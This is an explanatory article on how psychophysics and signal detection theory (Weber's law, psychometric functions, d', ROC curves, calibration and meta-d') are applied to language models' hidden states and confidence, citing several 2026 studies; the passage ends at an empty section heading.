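# Psychophysics methods applied to the hidden states of language models

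## Psychophysics, and the language model as its subject

Psychophysics is the part of psychology that measures how well an observer tells stimuli apart and infers from this how the observer represents them. The German physicist Gustav Theodor Fechner named the field in 1860, in *Elements of Psychophysics*. In a typical experiment, a person lifts two weights and says which is heavier, hundreds of times, and the experimenter analyzes the pattern of right and wrong answers. In recent years, researchers have replaced the human subject with language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots.

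One question of this kind is whether a model represents 9 and 10 as farther apart than 8 and 9. Both differences equal one, but people tell numbers apart largely by their ratio. Since 10/9 (1.11) is slightly smaller than 9/8 (1.125), a psychophysicist would expect the step from 9 to 10 to be slightly shorter if 10 were a number like any other. The experiment also needs a control, such as the numbers around 15, where the number of digits stays the same. With a person, the experimenter would collect errors and reaction times for many pairs and infer the distances from them. With a model whose internals are open, the experimenter can run each number through the model in the same few sentences, record the values the model computes, and measure the distances directly.

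Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, did this with six models. Across the models, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average of the other nearby steps, while the same ratio at 15 was between 0.92 and 1.07. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, reported several of the central experiments on this subject in his 2026 preprints. He used open models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters (the values set during training), and his results may not hold for larger or newer ones.

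### Thresholds, Weber's law and Fechner's inference

An observer's threshold is the smallest difference that the observer reliably notices. "Reliably" needs a number, because people are inconsistent: someone who lifts the same two weights twice may give two different answers. Psychophysicists therefore plot the proportion of correct answers against the size of the difference, and read the threshold off the curve. This curve is the psychometric function. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives its usual form:

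ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

Here x is the stimulus level and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with one parameter for its position and one for its steepness. The guess rate γ is the score of an observer who notices nothing, which is 0.5 when there are two options. The lapse rate λ covers errors unrelated to the stimulus, such as a slip of the finger. With γ = 0.5 and no lapses, the midpoint of F corresponds to a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, halfway between chance and a perfect score, which is why so many studies put the threshold at 75% correct. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* also puts the threshold at 75%, with a lapse rate of 1.75%.

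*Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies the same method to an image model that compares the strength of the correlation in two charts. It simulated 100 participants by giving the model fresh test images for each one, with 400 pairs for every base level of correlation. The threshold was the difference in correlation at which the fitted curve reached 75%. The model's thresholds were close to the human averages.

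Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist at Leipzig, had found the main regularity in such thresholds before Fechner wrote. If a person can just tell 105 grams from 100, the same person needs 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. The just-noticeable difference ΔS grows in proportion to the stimulus S:

ΔS / S = k

Psychophysicists call the ratio k the Weber fraction. It is 0.05 in the example and differs from one sense to another. Weber's law holds for many kinds of stimulus over a wide middle range but breaks down for very weak ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) applies the Weber fraction to numbers in language models. With a fraction of 0.20, an observer can just tell 50 from about 60, and 500 from about 600.

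Weber's own comparisons of weights and line segments, as Dzhafarov and Colonius describe them, took him no further than an empirical generalisation. Fechner wanted a scale of sensation, and he got one by adding an assumption: every just-noticeable difference, large or small in physical terms, is the same amount of sensation. One can then measure sensation by counting steps. With k = 0.05 the steps up from 100 grams lie at 105, 110.25, 115.76 and so on, and it takes about 14 of them to reach 200. From 200 to 400 it again takes about 14. Equal ratios of weight thus correspond to equal amounts of sensation E, and in the limit of small steps this gives a logarithm:

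E = c · ln(S / S₀)

with S₀ as the weakest stimulus that the observer notices and c as a constant. Fechner still defended the counting principle in the last year of his life. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, which appeared in English in 1987, he held that all measurement rests on adding up magnitudes that one judges to be equal.

The weak point is the step from discrimination to the internal scale. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, show how much it leaves open. They treat the internal response to a stimulus s as noisy, with a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). Two nearby stimuli are easy to tell apart if the mean changes fast relative to the noise, so they define sensitivity as |μ′(s)| / σ(s). Weber's law requires this quantity to fall off as 1/s. A logarithmic mean with constant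 noise meets the requirement, and it is Fechner's solution. Others meet it just as well:

| Mean response | Standard deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| log s | constant | proportional to 1/s |
| s | s | proportional to 1/s |
| (log s)² | log s | proportional to 1/s |

An observer with any of these three internal codes would show the same thresholds. Almost any steadily rising mean response would also produce them, given a suitable noise level. In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens had challenged Fechner by asking people to rate intensities with numbers. The ratings followed power laws, with exponents from 0.33 for the brightness of a small target to 3.5 for electric shock, and Stevens took them as a refutation of Fechner's logarithm. According to Zhou and colleagues, the ratings and the thresholds are compatible if the noise grows in proportion to the mean response.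 Reaching that conclusion requires both kinds of behavioural measurement and an assumption about what ratings reflect. Researchers have searched for Fechner's logarithm in the nervous system for more than a century without a clear result.

### What a language model computes

Before a language model processes text, a separate routine cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. The model receives each token's position in that list rather than letters or quantities. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, "9" is token 24 and "10" is token 605. These positions don't indicate that ten is one more than nine, so whatever the model has learned about the size of numbers comes from its training on text. In Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, each digit is a separate token, so "10" takes one more token than "9".

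The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the vector based on the preceding tokens. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Both also have 32 layers, so each token has 33 vectors, including the starting one. When a number in the input spans several tokens, Cacioli uses the hidden state of the last token.

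From the final hidden state the model computes a logit for every token in its list: a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose the options are "A" and "B", and the logit, or score, of A is 2 higher than that of B. If we ignore all other tokens, the model outputs A with a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. At T = 0 it always outputs A. Temperature is applied only at the last step, so a given input produces the same hidden states and logits at every setting, and the logit difference stays at 2.

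### How the model differs from a human subject

The case for applying methods from the study of the mind to language models is partly an analogy. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that these models are powerful and hard to understand in much the way the human mind has been, and that cognitive science has tools for understanding such systems. The analogy fails in several respects, and some of the differences make experiments easier.

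The largest advantage of using an open language model as the subject is that researchers can read its hidden states, and can also change them while the model runs and see whether its answers change. In a person, the internal scale has to be inferred from behaviour, and the table above shows how loosely behaviour can constrain it. With an open model, researchers can check how good that inference is. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight models with a shared vocabulary of 5,000 words. In one task the model had to choose words by similarity from a set of options, and in the other it produced free associations. The researchers built a map of word similarities from each kind of behaviour and compared it with the map in the hidden states. Behaviour carried information about the hidden states, but how much depended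 on the task. The forced choices matched the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did, and they helped to predict hidden-state similarities for held-out words.

Researchers who can read a model's hidden states still need to test its behaviour. The base version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, arranges numbers in its hidden states at least as regularly as the instruction-trained version does. But it scored 50%, the level of chance, when Cacioli had it compare quantities.

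In classical psychophysics, the stimulus is physical, such as a weight on the hand or a tone in the ear, and the experimenter can measure it with instruments. A language model receives a string of tokens rather than a sensory signal, and the "magnitude" of the stimulus is the quantity that the string denotes. People also respond to the quantities that symbols denote. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer reported in 1967 that people pick the larger of two printed digits faster when the digits differ more in value, although the digits are no easier to see. The string is a model's only input, however, and "9" and "10" differ in length and sometimes in number of tokens as well as in value. A distance between their hidden states could reflect any of these differences.

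The theory of thresholds depends on noise, but a model with fixed settings always gives the same output to the same input. In Cacioli's check, even changing the number format of the computation made almost no difference, and the two versions correlated at 0.9999 or better. If an experimenter asks such a model a hundred times whether 9 or 10 is larger, it will be right every time or never. There is then no curve to fit, and in the formula of Zhou and colleagues the noise term would be zero and the sensitivity infinite.

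Raising the temperature brings randomness back, but it is a poor substitute because the threshold would then depend on a setting the experimenter chose. In the example with the logit difference of 2, the share of A answers was above 75% at one temperature and below it at another. Researchers mostly get variation by using many different comparisons instead. In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli used 1,500, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", with 50 pairs for each combination of five baselines and six ratios. The proportion correct is then a proportion of pairs, and it describes the model's performance on a class of problems, whereas a human psychometric function usually describes one person's performance on the same problem on different occasions. The two curves can therefore have the same shape and threshold for different reasons.

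Reaction time has no direct counterpart either, since the model makes one pass through its layers whether the comparison is easy or hard. Cacioli instead uses the size of the logit difference as a measure of confidence, and describes it as a proxy, not an equivalent. A model does have advantages over a human subject, because it does not tire and nothing carries over from the previous trial as long as the experimenter starts each one afresh.

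### The 2019 proposal and the tools that followed

Researchers began applying these methods to artificial systems a little before the current language models appeared. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind built Psychlab, a simulated laboratory in which AI agents take tests as human participants would. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) proposed an "artificial psychophysics" as a general way to detect bias in AI models, and borrowed the basic experiment of psychophysics, the choice between two alternatives.

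Their subjects were word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a single fixed vector. They tested which gender the vectors associate with an occupation. Each stimulus blended a female word c₁ and a male word c₂, with a share α of the male word, and combined the blend with an occupation w such as "electrician". The answer was whichever of the two gender words had the higher total similarity to this combination. They then looked for the point of subjective equivalence, the blend at which the two answers are equally likely. Without bias, this point should lie at α = 0.5. For "electrician" it was lower, so the answer could be male even when the male word made up less than half of the blend.

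One can solve their scoring rule for this point. Writing sim for the similarity of two vectors, the two scores are equal at

α* = ½ + [sim(w, c₁) − sim(w, c₂)] / [2 · (1 − sim(c₁, c₂))]

If the two gender words have a similarity of 0.8 and "electrician" is closer to the male word by 0.04, the flipping point is 0.4. With a single set of embeddings, the answer switches abruptly at that point from always female to always male, so there is no slope from which to estimate a just-noticeable difference. Liang and Acuna added noise by training 32 sets of embeddings on resampled versions of Wikipedia. They took the average of the 32 flipping points as the bias and their spread as the just-noticeable difference. The spread is useful because it measures how much the result depends on the sample of text, but it does not measure uncertainty within any one model.

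The method detected bias only moderately well. The points of equivalence correlated at 0.37 with the share of men in each occupation in American labour statistics, and Liang and Acuna note that an earlier test, which used sets of words, had reached 0.9. The "answers" also came from a rule that the experimenters wrote and applied to the vectors. A language model produces its own answers, which may or may not match its hidden states.

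Work on hidden states still uses the forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of the options shown. Models often favour an option because of its position or label, so experimenters present each pair in both orders, which is called counterbalancing. They have also added signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise (the sensitivity, d′) from how readily the observer answers "yes" (the criterion). *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), for example, showed models faint patterns and fitted psychometric functions to the share of "yes" answers. The separation matters in such a study because a model that tends to answer "yes" would otherwise appear to be good at detecting faint patterns. Representational similarity analysis, which came from neuroscience, does not require the model to answer.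 It compares the distances between the hidden states for every pair of stimuli with the distances predicted by a theory, such as Fechner's logarithmic law.

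## How signal detection theory separates sensitivity from bias

Suppose an experimenter shows an observer a faint pattern on half the trials and a blank screen on the rest, and asks each time whether the pattern was there. To allow for a tendency to say "yes", the experimenter needs both the hit rate H, the share of pattern trials answered "yes", and the false-alarm rate F, the share of blank trials answered "yes". Signal detection theory converts these into one measure of sensitivity and one of bias.

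The theory assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence x, and that the observer says "yes" if x exceeds a criterion k. The evidence varies from trial to trial. In the simplest version it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds of trial, and its mean is 0 without the signal and d′ with it. If Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, then

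F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

The function z reverses Φ and turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The neutral place for the criterion is halfway between the two means, at d′/2. The measure of bias, c, is the distance of the criterion from that point:

c = k − d′/2 = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

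A negative c means that the observer says "yes" readily, and a positive c means that the observer is reluctant to. Two observers show why the separation matters:

| Observer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 | 84% |
| B | 0.977 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 74% |

B scores ten points lower than A but detects the patterns equally well. If B used a stricter criterion for answering "yes", the difference would disappear. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common correction, still gives 0.68 for A and 0.48 for B.

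Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until they learned that part of the reason was that they used different criteria. Similarly, quality-control inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed, so improving their eyesight would not solve the problem.

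Researchers can compute both measures from the observer's answers alone, so they can also use them on models whose hidden states they cannot read. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judge whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. In further experiments, the prompt included a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and c shifted in the direction that fitted the warning for all three models.

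### Forced choice and the ROC curve

In a forced choice between two stimuli, the observer receives two amounts of evidence and picks the stimulus with the larger one. The difference between the two amounts has a mean of d′ and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The proportion of correct answers p is the chance that this difference is positive:

p = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 · z(p)

For d′ = 2, the formula gives about 92% correct answers in a forced choice. The same sensitivity gives at most 84% in a yes/no task with equal numbers of signal and noise trials. The usual forced-choice threshold of 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. The formula contains no criterion, but it assumes that the observer has no preference for either position, which is often false for language models.

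An observer with a fixed d′ can produce many pairs of hit and false-alarm rates by moving the criterion. Plotting the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Observers A and B are two points on the same curve. Guessing gives the diagonal H = F, which has an area of 0.5 under it, and perfect discrimination gives an area of 1.

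The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial yields more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial, which is also the proportion of correct answers in a two-alternative forced-choice task. For d′ = 2 it is 0.92. This interpretation holds whatever the shape of the two distributions, and machine-learning researchers widely use the area, which they call AUC or AUROC. To get several points on the curve from one experiment, psychologists ask for confidence ratings and treat each boundary between steps of the scale as a separate criterion, so a six-step scale gives five points.

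### When the two distributions differ in width

A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot show whether signal and noise have the same standard deviation. Several pairs can. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the signal has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then z(H) = (μ − k)/σ while z(F) is still −k. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line, the z-ROC:

z(H) = μ/σ + (1/σ) · z(F)

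Its slope s = 1/σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal. It is 1 if the two are equal and less than 1 if the signal varies more. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, on visual perception, found a median slope of 0.86 in a human detection task. *Imagery* attributes slopes below 1 to a signal that fluctuates across trials, which adds to the noise variance. With a slope of 0.86, the added variance would be about a third of the noise variance.

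When the variances are unequal, d′ depends on the criterion. Take μ = 2 and σ = 1.25, which gives a slope of 0.8. An observer with k = 0 has z(H) = 1.6 and z(F) = 0, so d′ is 1.6. If the same observer moves the criterion to 2, d′ rises to 2.0. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* checked its listeners for this dependence, since d′ should be similar at every level of confidence if the variances are equal.

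The measure d_a corrects for the difference by dividing the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2] = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

In the example, d_a is 1.77 at both criteria. For normal distributions, it also equals √2 · z(ROC area), so each can be computed from the other.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) treated a model's correct answers as signal and its wrong ones as noise, and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. At a temperature of 1, the slopes ranged from 0.54 to 0.84. The preprint defines s as the noise's standard deviation divided by the signal's, but its formula for d_a has s · z(H) − z(F) in the last bracket, which would be right only for the inverse ratio. In the example above, the printed formula gives 1.41 at one criterion and 2.21 at the other. The reported values of d_a also fit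 poorly with the reported areas. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, Mistral-7B has an area of 0.713, which corresponds to a d_a of 0.80, but the preprint reports 1.97. The areas are safer to rely on. Cacioli advises caution about the d_a values for this model because they change with how he groups the data, while the areas hardly change.

### Measuring d′ in the hidden states

In an open model, researchers can read the evidence directly from the hidden states. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case, in which a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist. The scores are the evidence, so anyone can see how they overlap between children with and without the disorder.

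Signal detection theory needs one number for each stimulus, but a hidden state has thousands. Researchers reduce them to one with a probe, a simple model trained to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe has a direction w, a vector with as many entries as the hidden state h, and the evidence is the projection x = w · h. The easiest choice for w is the mean hidden state of one class of stimuli minus that of the other. The experimenter treats the two classes as signal and noise, computes d′ or the ROC area from the projections, and repeats this for every layer. This requires no answer from the model and no criterion.

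*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) used this method to study steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Steering works much better on some datasets than on others. The projections of the two classes were well separated on the nine most steerable datasets and overlapped on the nine least steerable. The study calls its measure d′, but the formula divides by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, so it is d_a by the definition above.

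The difference of means isn't always the direction that best separates the classes. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8 within each class, and the classes differ by 1 on the first coordinate only. Projecting onto the difference of means uses the first coordinate alone and gives d′ = 1. But the second coordinate contains much of the same noise, and subtracting 0.8 times its value from the first raises d′ to 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67. With 4,096 coordinates, finding the best combination requires estimating more than eight million variances and covariances, usually from far fewer items.

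In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used paired examples to try to detect false statements from the hidden states of three models with about 7 billion parameters. Almost all of the signal lay along one direction, the difference of means, and detection fell to chance when they removed it. Classifiers that used every dimension still did better than the one-dimensional projection. A method that estimates the covariances cautiously closed about 73% of that gap. So signal detection theory's one-dimensional model is a fair description, at least for their paired examples, but d′ depends on which direction is chosen.

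The ROC area is the more common measure in this literature. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states, before it answers, predict how sensitive it is to shortcuts in a family of related physics questions. In a model from Alibaba's Qwen series, the best probe was at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through, and had an area of 0.76, which corresponds to a d_a of 1.0 if the projections are roughly normal. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.65, or a d_a of 0.55. This baseline is needed because any difference in wording between the two classes also separates the hidden states.

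Other studies compare stimuli in pairs. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fitted a probe to one collection of sentences and tested it on another made up of minimal pairs, each with a grammatical sentence and an almost identical ungrammatical one. It counted how often the grammatical sentence received the higher score. This is a forced choice made with the hidden states, but the proportion correct, p, cannot be converted directly with d′ = √2 · z(p), because two sentences that share most of their words also share much of their noise. If the noise correlates at r within pairs, the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√[2(1 − r)]). With d′ = 1, this gives 76% when r = 0 and 94% when r = 0.8.

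### Neurometric functions

Neuroscientists faced a similar task when they began to record from single neurons while an animal made judgments. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, trained rhesus monkeys to report the direction in which a noisy display of dots was moving. They compared the monkeys' performance with that of single neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. The experimenter can set the difficulty by changing the coherence, the share of dots that move together. The psychometric function plots how often the monkey answers correctly against coherence.

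For the neurons, one imagines an ideal observer who sees only the firing rates of a neuron tuned to the direction of motion and of another tuned to the opposite direction, and who picks the direction of the neuron that fires more. The ideal observer's score at each coherence gives the neurometric function. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* fits the same curve to both functions:

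p = 1 − ½ · exp[−(C/α)^β]

C is the coherence, β sets the steepness, and α is the threshold, the coherence at which p is 82%. The thresholds of the neurons and the monkeys are therefore in the same units, and on average the neurons were about as sensitive as the monkeys.

The ideal observer's score is the area under an ROC curve, and one can estimate it by repeatedly comparing randomly drawn responses. *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex*, a study of touch, drew one of five responses to a neuron's preferred direction and one of ten responses to another direction, repeated this 500 times, and counted how often the first was larger. For a language model, the projection of the hidden state replaces the firing rate. A researcher could plot how often the larger of two quantities has the larger projection, for each ratio between them, and compare this with how often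 the model answers correctly. If the projections identify the larger quantity more often than the answers do, the hidden states contain information that the model fails to use in its answers.

Britten and colleagues could choose which neurons to record and match the display to them, but they had to use the firing rates as measured. A probe's output, by contrast, depends on weights that the researcher fits to the data, and a probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 of them.

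### Why a probe needs new items

Suppose two classes have 100 items each, and the hidden states are 4,096 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, with no real difference between the classes. The two class means will still differ a little in every coordinate, with a variance of 2/100. Over 4,096 coordinates the squared differences add up to about 82, so the means lie about 9 standard deviations apart along the line that connects them. A researcher who computed d′ along this line on the same items would get about 9, although the expected value on new items is 0. The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, which makes the error smaller, but 100 independent dimensions would still produce a d′ of about 1.4 even with no real difference between the classes.

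*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes d′ from the training items, so its values overstate how far apart the classes are. They can still help to rank datasets of similar size.

Holding out individual items for testing is not enough if the training data includes near copies of them. *Confidence Without Cause* therefore held out whole families of questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looked for signs of correctness in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage step by step instead of writing it from left to right. It split the data into five parts for training and testing, and kept all attempts at the same problem in the same part so that a probe couldn't score well by detecting which problem an attempt belonged to.

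Choosing the best layer also inflates the result. With a standard error of 0.04 for each area, the best of 32 uninformative and independent layers would reach about 0.58 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual inflation is smaller. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the maximum over layers and acknowledges that it used the same scores to select the layer. *Confidence Without Cause* avoids this problem in one test, which applied a fixed probe at layer 16 to fifteen families written afterwards. The area was 0.82, higher than before. However, the new families contained two types of shortcut, and the probe generally gave high scores to one type and low scores to the other, so part of the 0.82 reflects the difference between the types.

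### What counts as noise and as a trial

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that in memory experiments, a person's evidence varies because some studied words seem more familiar than others, and because attention and neural activity fluctuate even when the word is the same. A language model with fixed settings has only the first kind of variation. Its "noise" is the spread between items the researcher put in the same class, so its d′ describes a direction and a set of items together.

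The choice of items can therefore change d′ without any change in the model. Suppose the class means are 2 units apart and the projections have a standard deviation of 1 when all sentences follow one template, so d′ is 2. If the researcher adds other templates and the standard deviation rises to 2, d′ falls to 1. The higher value is correct for the single-template set, but gives little information about how well the model separates the two classes in ordinary text.

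Wording is another possible source of variation, and researchers can measure its contribution by presenting each item in several versions. *Confidence Without Cause* used four versions, and its probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.747 on a single version and 0.760 on the average of all four, although at slightly different layers. If wording had been the only source of noise, averaging four versions would have halved the standard deviation and raised the area to about 0.91. Most of the overlap must therefore have come from differences between the questions.

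Random sampling also adds variation, although some researchers have compared the temperature to a criterion. The source of the noise determines how many independent observations there are. Someone who runs ten sentences through a deterministic model a hundred times each has a thousand rows of data but only ten independent observations. A formula that treats the rows as independent would give a standard error ten times too small. The error is less extreme with slightly different versions of the same sentence. If each item appears m times and its results correlate at r, N trials are equivalent to about N/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. Twenty versions of each sentence with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 1,000 trials to about 95.

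*LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports 168,000 trials from 8,000 questions put to three models at seven temperatures. Cacioli calculates confidence intervals separately for each condition, in which every question occurs once, so he doesn't count repetitions as new questions. Researchers who pool repetitions can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole items or families instead of single trials.

Even when trials are truly independent, a very large number of them can make negligible differences statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task, enough to have this effect, so they also defined a range of differences too small to matter in practice. By this standard, some of the statistically significant differences between models were inconclusive.

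## Signal detection applied to a model's confidence

Researchers can also use signal detection theory to measure how well an observer's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A right answer counts as the signal, and the observer's confidence is the evidence. The hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. Psychologists call this second-order (or type 2) detection, to distinguish it from the first-order task of answering the question. The area under its ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

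A language model can state its confidence when asked, but its token probabilities already supply a measure. If an answer has n tokens and the model gave token i a probability of pᵢ, the length-normalised log-probability is

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 has an L of −0.46. Without the division by n, long answers would look doubtful just because they are long. The log probabilities of ten tokens at 0.9 each add up to −1.05, which is lower than the log probability of a single token at 0.4 (−0.92).

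### Calibration error and sensitivity

Most evaluations of a model's confidence report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. The researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b, and weights it by the number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

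| Model | Confidence | ECE (ten equal bins) | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the others (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |
| E | 99% on right answers, 98% on wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 |

C and D are both perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. E is badly overconfident, yet a user could remove all its errors by discarding every answer with confidence below 99%. Relabelling E's confidence scale would correct its overconfidence, but no relabelling would make C's confidence useful for finding errors.

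### Temperature as a criterion

In human experiments, paying observers more for hits makes them say "yes" more readily. This shifts their criterion but leaves their sensitivity, d′, roughly unchanged. In a March 2026 study of 168,000 trials, Cacioli tested his prediction that temperature would likewise shift the criterion in a language model's confidence without changing sensitivity. He used factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. A program marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with reference answers, and L served as the evidence.

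On TriviaQA, the base model's criterion, c, rose from −2.51 to −1.43, so fewer of its answers counted as confident. Sensitivity, measured by the area under the ROC curve, also rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, depending on the model and question set. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the area rose from 0.620 to 0.764. Accuracy fell in every condition.

The prediction failed because temperature changes the model's answers as well as its confidence in them. Suppose a model at a low temperature gets 60 of 100 questions right, with a ROC area of 0.70. At a higher temperature, random sampling replaces ten of the right answers with wrong ones so improbable that their L is lower than that of every right answer. Accuracy drops to 50%. Ten of the 50 errors are now trivial to detect, so the area rises to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, although the model's knowledge has not changed.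 To move only the criterion, a researcher would have to keep the answers and their log-probabilities fixed and shift the cut-off between "confident" and "unsure".

L also mixes correctness with fluency, which weakens it as a measure of confidence. A model generates wording to which it assigns high probability, so its errors are fluent by construction, while a correct answer in someone else's phrasing is less fluent. Cacioli ran the reference answers through the models and found that, in most conditions, their L was no higher than that of the models' own wrong answers (d_a of about 0). Against randomly chosen wrong answers, the same reference answers reached a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. Cacioli planned to repeat the analysis with the logit of the first token, which fluency should affect less, but did not complete it.

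He also concluded that instruction tuning mainly moves the criterion. At a temperature of 1, the two versions of Llama-3-8B differed by only 0.055 in d_a but by 0.48 in c. The ROC areas, the more reliable measure in this study, don't support that conclusion. At a temperature of 1.5, the area was 0.850 for the base model and 0.795 for the instruction-tuned model, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This suggests that tuning also made confidence less informative.

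Prompts can shift a model's criterion, as payment for hits can shift a person's, but they can also change its sensitivity. When Cacioli told two instruction-tuned models to be conservative, they refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. Their criterion, c, moved by at most 0.11, and their sensitivity, d_a, fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Warnings about risk shifted the criterion more in the two-choice tasks of Servajean and Servajean, where the criterion concerns the answer itself. GPT-5's c was below −0.6 when the prompt called one answer risky and above 0.6 when it called the other risky. Its sensitivity, d′, also differed by 18% to 41% between some of the prompts.

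### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The second-order ROC area depends on how well the observer does the first-order task. Consider an ideal observer in a task with two equally likely stimuli, where the evidence has means of −d′/2 and +d′/2 and a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers according to the sign of the evidence and reports being sure when the evidence is more than t away from zero. The second-order hit and false-alarm rates are then

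H₂ = Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2)

F₂ = Φ(−d′/2 − t) / Φ(−d′/2)

With t = 1, an observer with d′ = 2 is sure of 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. An observer with d′ = 1 is sure of 45% and 22%. The second observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well, even though both observers use all the evidence they have.

Meta-d′ corrects for this by running the calculation backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the experimenter recorded. Its ratio to the actual d′ is the M-ratio:

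M = meta-d′ / d′

If an observer with a d′ of 2 were sure of 45% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, meta-d′ would be 1 and M would be 0.5. An M of 1 means the observer's confidence reflects all the information used to choose the answer. In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to several levels of confidence at once.

Servajean and Servajean asked their three models for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 after each two-choice answer, and found M-ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90, below 1 for every model in all three tasks. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the second-order ROC area correlated at 0.9 with d′, as expected if it partly measures first-order performance. GPT-5's area changed significantly from task to task, while its M-ratio did not. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher M-ratio but a smaller area when distinguishing spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp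 had when judging sentiment. The M-ratio is an imperfect correction, since recent work in psychology disputes that it is fully independent of d′ and of a general tendency to report high confidence.

The calculation requires a first-order decision between two kinds of stimulus. The sentiment task has positive and negative sentences, so one can count hits and false alarms and compute d′. A question such as "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" has one right answer and countless wrong ones, rather than two kinds of stimulus and a pair of answers. One can still label each answer right or wrong and compare the labels with confidence, but this yields only the second-order measure, with no d′ to put in the denominator.

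### A follow-up study and its corrections

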